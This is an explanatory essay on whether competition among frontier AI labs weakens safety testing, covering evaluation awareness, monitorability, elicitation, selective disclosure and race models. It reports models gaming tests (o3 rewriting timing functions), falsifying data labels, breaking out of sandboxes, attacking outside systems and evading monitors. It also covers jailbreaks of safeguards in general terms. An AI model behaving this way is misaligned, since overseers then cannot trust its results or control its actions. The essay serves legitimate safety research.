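# How competition between AI companies, and testing by rivals, affects the reliability of AI safety tests

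## Who tests frontier AI models and what makes a test reliable

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Before releasing a model, these companies run safety tests on it, usually called evaluations. These are structured trials of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards work. Governments and non-profit organisations also run such tests, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the work still happens inside the companies that build the models.

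The people who judge whether a model is safe to sell mostly work for the company that wants to sell it, and that company is competing with several others. Competition may lead it to test less because it is in a hurry, or to test more carefully, or at least more visibly, because its rivals are watching.

AI labs compete for customers, researchers and capital. In the autumn of 2026 they released flagship models in quick succession. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, then Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Labs often market their models by comparing them with rivals'. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2, it relayed a claim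 from an unnamed security firm that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The columnist Galetti (2026) wrote in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that on September 8 OpenAI postponed a planned trillion-dollar share sale because of concerns about AI safety. If that account is right, a bad safety finding can now cost a lab much more than a late product.

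### Three kinds of test

Some tests measure dangerous abilities by giving the model tasks that stand in for something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, and counting how many it completes. Anthropic, for instance, had Mythos 5.2 look for 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them. A high score on such a test is a warning but also a selling point, because customers who want to fix bugs and attackers who want to exploit them need the same skill.

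Other tests look at tendencies, meaning what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave but misbehaving would help. Help Net Security described one that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.2, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an independent evaluator (an organisation that tests models and builds no competing one), gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

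Safeguard tests examine the protections a company adds to a model, such as training it to refuse some requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers attack these protections, usually with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its own rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly forty times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system in some way.

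The labs don't all divide the field like this. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts for misuse, misuse safeguards and loss of control, and puts alignment (whether the model does what its makers intend) under loss of control. OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), covers ability, safeguards and comparisons between models. It leaves out tendencies, explaining that the effect of a test's set-up on them needs more work. This is a large omission, because the worst surprises of 2026 concerned what models chose to do.

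### From a score to a decision

Within an AI company, test results feed into a safety framework, a set of published rules on which results require which precautions. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks depend on tests done before release, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* calls the core empirical method for gauging whether a frontier system is safe.

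For example, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made it the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which the company's framework requires safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, set up monitoring that can page a human to stop a job, and paused work that did not comply. It then released the model with further protections for outside use.

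Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts who could develop a new one. Because of these results, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards from its previous release and sells the model in two versions. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits, is available only to vetted organisations. At both companies, the thresholds set the terms of the release but did not stop it.

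Testing sometimes leads to a delay or repairs. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says that a model is usually tested, fixed and tested again before a decision on release.

### Four examiners

The developer sees far more of a model than any other tester. It has the training data, every intermediate version of the model, and the chain of thought, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It also has records of past use that outsiders lack. To look for misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks with the new model in place of the old ones. But a clean result lets the developer sell sooner. If its tests miss a danger, it faces embarrassment and perhaps, if Galetti is right, a postponed share sale. Its incentives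 are therefore mixed, and the balance depends on how likely it thinks someone else is to find the problem.

When a developer picks an evaluator, the developer also decides what the evaluator can see and for how long. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with Astra but that it got four. Under a voluntary standard in the field, at least 20 are often necessary. Such evaluators mostly gain access. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, has said that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, though it takes no other payment, NPR reported. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators,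 whose staff work inside the company, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Government institutes and other outside testers depend less, or not at all, on being chosen by the developer. The most active is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within a government department, which sells no model and gains nothing from a launch. It still needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and the version it tests may differ from the one the public gets. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that the institute first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one. An outsider with no agreement with the developer can publish what it likes, but it can only test the product on sale, so it can't see what the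 model would do without its safeguards.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and published the results. OpenAI presented it as the first exercise of its kind. A rival testing a released model has roughly the same access as a paying customer, but unlike most outsiders it has experience building and testing models of about the same strength. An unflattering finding could win it customers, but could also hurt it if the other company tests its models next.

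### Six properties of a reliable test

A safety test is reliable when its published result gives people outside the company a sound basis for judging risk. This requires six conditions, any one of which can fail while the others are met.

A reliable test has to measure the real risk, which is hard even when the test is simple. Anthropic's researchers argued, in a paper that Kumari summarised, that a model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress needs a humane answer and a pointer to help. Scores can also overstate what a model can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given rate of success. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking,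 where the model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. A test may also be broken. UK AISI described a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. During that test, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system.

All of these problems can be fixed, at least in principle. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a deeper problem because the model may behave differently when it notices. Apollo Research (2026) traces it to models' general ability to reason about their own circumstances, which they acquire as training makes them more capable. Companies can hardly remove evaluation awareness without also removing that ability.

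The most recent evidence is UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from December 2. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

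A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so 96% would be a poor estimate of how often the test misled anyone. Anthropic's own measure is narrower. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal states, and they count only the test transcripts in which those readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. By that count, the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, as cheema (2026) noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness pushed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair, because the 43% figure alone doesn't show readers how much to discount the good results.

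OpenAI tried to measure how much evaluation awareness affects its test results. In its replay of staff coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of replays compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI dropped the cases in which either model voiced such awareness, Astra still produced about 57% fewer. This is somewhat reassuring, but the correction works only for awareness that the model writes down. In UK AISI's mathematics tests, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while no earlier model had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. These results suggest that Astra can do much more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could.

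Monitoring a model in use is the usual backstop when a test may mislead, but it is weakening too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are declining, some faster than the institute had expected. In one experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

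Tests of tendency are still useful when a model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion weakens good behaviour as evidence more than it weakens bad behaviour. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model voiced awareness of the test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers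 advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to believe that nothing is real.

The sandbox test of Mythos 5.2 fails almost solely on this property. Anthropic ran many hard scenarios and published the 3.1% result. It also reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Nobody can say whether the 3.1% result would hold when the model doesn't think it is being tested.

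A reliable test also needs strong elicitation, which is everything an examiner does to bring out a model's full ability or its worst behaviour, such as providing better tools, more attempts and more computing time. Much of this depends on the harness, the software around the model that lets it use tools and keep track of a long job. Weak elicitation can understate a model's ability even when the model isn't hiding anything. UK AISI ran models through simulated networks with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and then with 100 million. The larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. An examiner who stopped at 10 million tokens could choose the right tasks, test well before launch and report the score honestly, but the score would still seriously understate what an attacker with more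 money could do. OpenAI advises evaluators to call such a result a lower bound. Safeguards can also look stronger than they are if the examiner's attacks are weak. Against GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts built a custom harness that reused one jailbreak pattern from step to step, and it worked across all the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied.

Reliability also depends on coverage, meaning whether anyone tested for the risks that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a hacking test in January 2026 during which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The test may have been a sound measure of hacking ability, but it was not designed to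 score whether the model would break into an outside system, and Anthropic learned of the incident only in August. Its first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the case. Staff found it while gathering material to share with METR, and Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. Similar delays were common that summer. In all the incidents that had come to light by then, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the people in charge took at least several days to notice, and sometimes weeks or months.

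Many safety tests ask a model a single question and grade a single answer, so they can miss harm that develops over a conversation. Anthropic's researchers gave the example of a user who presents a romance scam, one step at a time, as an effort to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, so the model would pass a test that graded each answer separately.

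A test also has to be finished before the decision it is meant to inform. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra may have attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, in which case the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. UK AISI was still running experiments to check this when OpenAI released the model and published the results. The testing was careful and OpenAI reported it fully, but the evidence needed to judge how serious the attacks were came too late to inform the launch.

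Safety tests also need to inform decisions made before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the company's test environment and spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the problem they were working on. The models had not yet been released to the public, so a test timed for the launch would have come too late. OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use it.

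The company has to report the result candidly, which takes more than not lying. Suppose a test passes an unsafe model 20% of the time. A company that runs the test once and publishes whatever happens has a 20% chance of showing a pass. If it instead runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only the best result, the model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The company then has a 67% chance of showing a pass, even though every number it publishes is true.

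If we also assume that the reader starts at even odds on whether the model is safe, and that a safe model passes any one version 90% of the time, a single honest pass should lower the reader's probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 18%. The best of five lowers it only to about 40%, because a safe model will almost always have a pass to show and an unsafe one usually will too. A company that publishes only the best result withholds much stronger evidence. The most likely record for an unsafe model is one pass and four failures, which is about 900 times as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one. Real versions of a test resemble one another, so the inflation in practice would be smaller than this (if all five always agreed, there would be none). This practice is called selective disclosure, and a vague summary or a system card that comes late or not at all can have the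 same effect.

Last, a bad result has to lead to changes, and sometimes it clearly does. After OpenAI's testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than before, the company adjusted where both models refuse high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, the ease with which a monitor can catch the model misbehaving, is a harder case. OpenAI measured it in several ways before release. In some tests, researchers instructed the model to evade the monitor, so a suspicion of being tested would not have spoiled the result. They found a substantial drop from earlier models, which OpenAI reported in the system card's overview. It released the model anyway, on the ground that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety limits.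 OpenAI also extended its monitoring to outside customers' use of the model with tools, but that monitoring relies in part on the same written reasoning that Astra had become better at controlling. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was better still at evading such monitors in some tests. One can defend both releases, since a better-behaved model needs less monitoring. But the evidence for better behaviour comes largely from tests that the model increasingly recognises as tests, and it is hard to say how bad the monitorability results would have had to be for OpenAI to withhold either model.

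Competition may therefore strengthen some of these six properties of a safety test and weaken others, so its effect on each is a separate question.

1. Do companies in a race put effort into tests that still measure the real risk when a model suspects it is in one, or do they settle for tests that it passes?
2. Does an examiner push harder to bring out the worst in a competitor's model than in its own?
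3. Which risks drop off the list as a launch date gets close, and which ones does a company add because a rival went looking for them?
4. If another company's launch sets the date, are the results in before the decision?
5. Will a company publish its bad results when its rivals publish theirs, or only when it expects somebody else to find them?
6. And if the result is bad, will the company hold the model back while a competitor releases its own?

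## The argument that rivalry cuts testing short

The usual worry about competition between AI companies is that it leaves too little time for safety tests. The argument has three premises: testing takes time or weakens the product, releasing first brings an advantage, and a company whose badly tested model causes a disaster bears only part of the loss. If all three are true, each company will test less than all of them would prefer, because a company that tests for longer loses ground to its rivals while they share the benefits of the added safety.

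The argument does not assume that any company is reckless. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this to mean that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

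### Are the premises true?

Testing clearly takes resources, and the most demanding tests for biological misuse need custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning (training the model further on specialised examples, to see what a determined expert could get out of it). But some tests also help a company commercially. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated this as the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The premise holds best for dangers that ordinary customers never meet, such as help with building a weapon, because testing longer for those doesn't make the product more attractive.

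The strength of the incentive to be first is harder to estimate. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how strong it would have to be to explain a given speed. In Gan's scenario, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, but every lab's speed adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all of them. The labs spend half their computing power on this research, and at that speed one more month of delay would remove about 8.3 points of cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk. Impatience for profit and each lab's neglect of the hazard to the others would explain refusing that delay only if it removed less than about 0.75 points, so the prize has to account for the rest.

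This suggests that the third premise, about who bears the harm from a disaster, isn't enough to support the argument alone. It doesn't measure the strength of the prize, because Gan set that to whatever makes the labs race at the assumed speed. Gan also compared the racing labs with labs under a common rule, and asked how much of the extra catastrophe risk comes from the prize and how much from harm to others that the labs don't count. The split depends on the scenario. When full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. When the risk is 25%, the prize accounts for 44%, slightly less than the uncounted harm.

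The third premise also weakens as the disaster gets bigger, because a catastrophe that ends the whole industry also ends the profits of the company that caused it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed two firms that continually choose how fast to go. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone). When the risk is intermediate, the firms may either race or hold each other back, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. So companies might restrain themselves without outside rules if the danger is large and they believe it is. They have no such reason for restraint if the disaster would be smaller, hurting the public badly but the industry only a little.

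These papers assume that companies calculate, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked at what people do. They paired 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Raising the ceiling from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The most robust predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind seemed to matter too, though less consistently. The researchers had not planned these last analyses, and the setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't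 test the third premise. But it fits the idea that a company might cut its tests because a rival seems to have done so, even when the danger to itself is large.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the argument as a simple game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

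A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Testing is one of the precautions that make up s and has no separate variable in this game.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. If it chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of success would be slightly less than s − Δ. If the trailing team stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the trailing team gets (1 − e)s. The trailing team will therefore stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader picks the highest safety that satisfies this,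 which is Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to losing, which gives it nothing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the trailing team can't get ahead even by cutting its own safety to zero. With the same lead, halving the enmity to 0.5 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

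A close race is therefore more dangerous, while a team that is well ahead can be careful with less risk of losing. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits this only in part. thezvi argued that Anthropic, which then had a clear edge at the high end, could now hold back its own strongest models for a while, as the leader in the game could. But OpenAI, which had just held a model back, was behind, and in the game the trailing team has the lower level of safety. One possible explanation is that the game has a single race with a single prize. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so skipping one release probably hurt it much less than losing the game's only prize would have.

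### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues solved the game under three assumptions about information. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, all capabilities are public. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, their formulas give disaster risks of 0%, 33% and 42% respectively, so the risk rises as the teams know more.

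If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which can happen even between two strong teams. Public information can therefore be riskier than private information, but the order can reverse when the teams are less hostile and skill matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. It is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

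A company that tests a competitor's unreleased model for dangerous abilities also learns how close the competitor's abilities are to its own. If the two are nearly level, each has more reason to cut its own precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoided this problem when they tested each other's models in 2025, because those models were already on the market. Tests of a model's tendencies or safeguards reveal less about who is ahead than tests of its abilities do, so rivals can exchange them at less risk.

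Later work suggests that the original result is too pessimistic about information. In the 2013 game, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of states competing for military technology, including AI. In this model, one side's chance of winning is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where k₁ is that side's performance after precautions, k₂ is the other side's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.3 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 2 and a 99.8% chance when m is 20.

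In this version, revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private. Ordinary AI releases look like a race of low decisiveness, because the companies keep overtaking one another and a late model can still sell. The 2013 result may still apply if the companies come to believe that one breakthrough will decide the race.

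Both games model what happens when a company learns its rival's ability. To slow down, a company also needs to know whether its rival has slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, two firms each push a dangerous technology forward until they choose to stop, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection removes those equilibria but doesn't always help. If a firm is only moderately sure that its rival is rational, faster detection can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first.

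Their September paper looks at abilities that a company has developed but not yet released. The longer these stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is for both to keep to a slower pace. Tests of released models, like those of 2025, don't address this problem. To support a mutual slowdown, a rival or somebody else would have to see what the companies are running internally. But if this showed that the two companies were level, it could set off a race between them. An outside examiner who reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed pace would partly avoid this problem.

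### How long the tests lasted

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its newest models from months to days, based on accounts from eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers (*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, had gone through up to six months of testing, and one person said that testers found dangerous abilities only two months in (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which was then unreleased.

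The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. They also complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models for the specialised tests it had committed to, which check whether a model could help make biological weapons. Some testers worked on checkpoints, versions saved partway through development, and so never saw the model that OpenAI released. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

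OpenAI said that automating some of the tests had let it spend less time on them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Most of the story rests on anonymous testimony, including the drop in testing time from six months to days and the motive for it. Testers know how long they had, but they may not know why the company chose the launch date. The gap in fine-tuning is easier to check, because OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for the older GPT-4o.

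TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR, the non-profit evaluator, criticised the process under its own name. METR said that it had relatively little time with o3 and o4-mini and used only simple harnesses, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The Decoder reported that METR's evaluation of o3 before release lasted three weeks, so evidently not every tester had "just days", though three weeks is still short compared with six months. During the evaluation, METR caught o3 gaming its tests in about 1–2% of cases. In one, the model rewrote the timing functions so that its program appeared to run extremely fast.

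The 2026 evidence depends less on unnamed people. It is publicly documented that Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio had four. In June, OpenAI gave METR good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). But METR's measurement of the model's time horizon was not robust, because it depended heavily on METR's scoring choices, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" finding and fixing weaknesses in the safeguards. The comparison is rough because the models and kinds of test differ, but it looks as though a company allows its own staff more time than it allows outsiders.

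The known testing times are too incomplete for a proper time series, because they are only the ones that somebody chose to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of a test and what the tester publishes.

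### Does a short test have to be a weak one?

OpenAI's reply about automation is partly right. Software can run in an afternoon what took a team weeks in 2023, so counting days overstates how much testing has been lost. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and some problems take time to appear. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) gives the examples of groups of models working together, long-running tasks, and models with memory, and expects such problems to become more common as models improve.

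A few hours can be enough to find a serious flaw. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards, so outsiders had to rely on the company's word.

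Short tests are much worse at showing that no flaw is left. Suppose testers need six hours on average to find a given flaw and are equally likely to find it in any hour of work. In three eight-hour days, they would miss it only about 2% of the time. The time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold between two earlier generations of models. If the next flaw took forty times as long to find, or 240 hours on average, testers would miss it about 90% of the time in the same three days. As safeguards improve, a clean result from a test of fixed length becomes weaker evidence that no flaw is left.

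Testing also continues after release, and needs to, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the product changes, as Brundage and colleagues note. In 2025 METR likewise told OpenAI's customers that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself. For some dangers METR also extrapolates from trends to models that don't exist yet, as it did when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its judgement depends less on the final days before a launch.

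Testing a model after release leaves it in use until its flaws are found. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 the US government barred foreigners from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model be used to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and brought it back on July 1 with better protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and no more useful to an attacker than other public models. The system worked in that somebody caught the problem within three days, but a more serious flaw would have been open to attackers for just as long. Companies also use models internally before launch, and Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that these "haven't necessarily gone through a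 bunch of safety testing", according to Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*.

### What would show that rivalry is the cause

Proof that tests had become shorter wouldn't show that rivalry was the cause. Automation could have shortened them, or staff who have tested several similar models may see less reason to start from scratch. Evaluators can also be short of staff. METR says its limited capacity may lead it to measure models late or skip them. Its list of evaluations includes six reports done with developers in 2025 but only two in the first nine months of 2026. In that time it also took on reviews of companies' wider risk assessments, so the drop may reflect a choice about how to use its staff.

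Governments also affect the timing. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first because the US government asked it to. A US order of June 2026 asks developers for voluntary access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the figure had been 90 days, and describes the White House as anxious not to slow American labs while Chinese labs are moving fast. If that is the reason, the window was shortened mainly by rivalry between countries, not companies.

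If rivalry shortens testing, a company should test for less time when a competitor is about to launch and for longer when it is comfortably ahead. Automation and habit would shorten testing steadily whatever competitors did. GPT-4's six months of testing came when OpenAI had few close rivals, and o3's short tests came when it had several, which fits the rivalry explanation. But OpenAI had also automated more of its testing by then, so these two models aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

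Effort would be a better measure of testing than days. If staff hours, computing time and the number of risks covered all rose while the testing period shrank, OpenAI's defence would be a good one. If they fell, automation would not explain the shorter period. Launches delayed by a government request would also be useful evidence, because the delay gives a company time that competition had not allowed, and one could check whether it used that time for more tests. The most direct evidence would be internal messages showing that a company brought a launch forward after a competitor's announcement and cut testing to meet the new date.

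Very little of this is public, but one proposal would produce some of it as a by-product. annawang proposes that companies file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The filings would record the date when testing could have begun. A minimum period that applied to every company would also remove the advantage of testing for less time. Gan's results, which concern development speed, suggest that including every company matters a great deal. When one lab alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

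## Safety rules that depend on what rivals release

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, the same test result can require different safeguards depending on what other companies do. A company could instead use its framework to resist competitive pressure, by committing in advance to the safeguards each result requires, which a rival's launch shouldn't change.

### What the rules say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases a model with a "High" level of a dangerous ability, such as helping novices make known biological weapons. An exception added in April 2025, in the section on marginal risk, covers cases where another developer builds or releases a system at that level, or at the higher "Critical" level, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm"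 this, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires for that ability.

OpenAI may change its safety rules in response to a rival's release only if it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It had expected to revise the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra has now reached.

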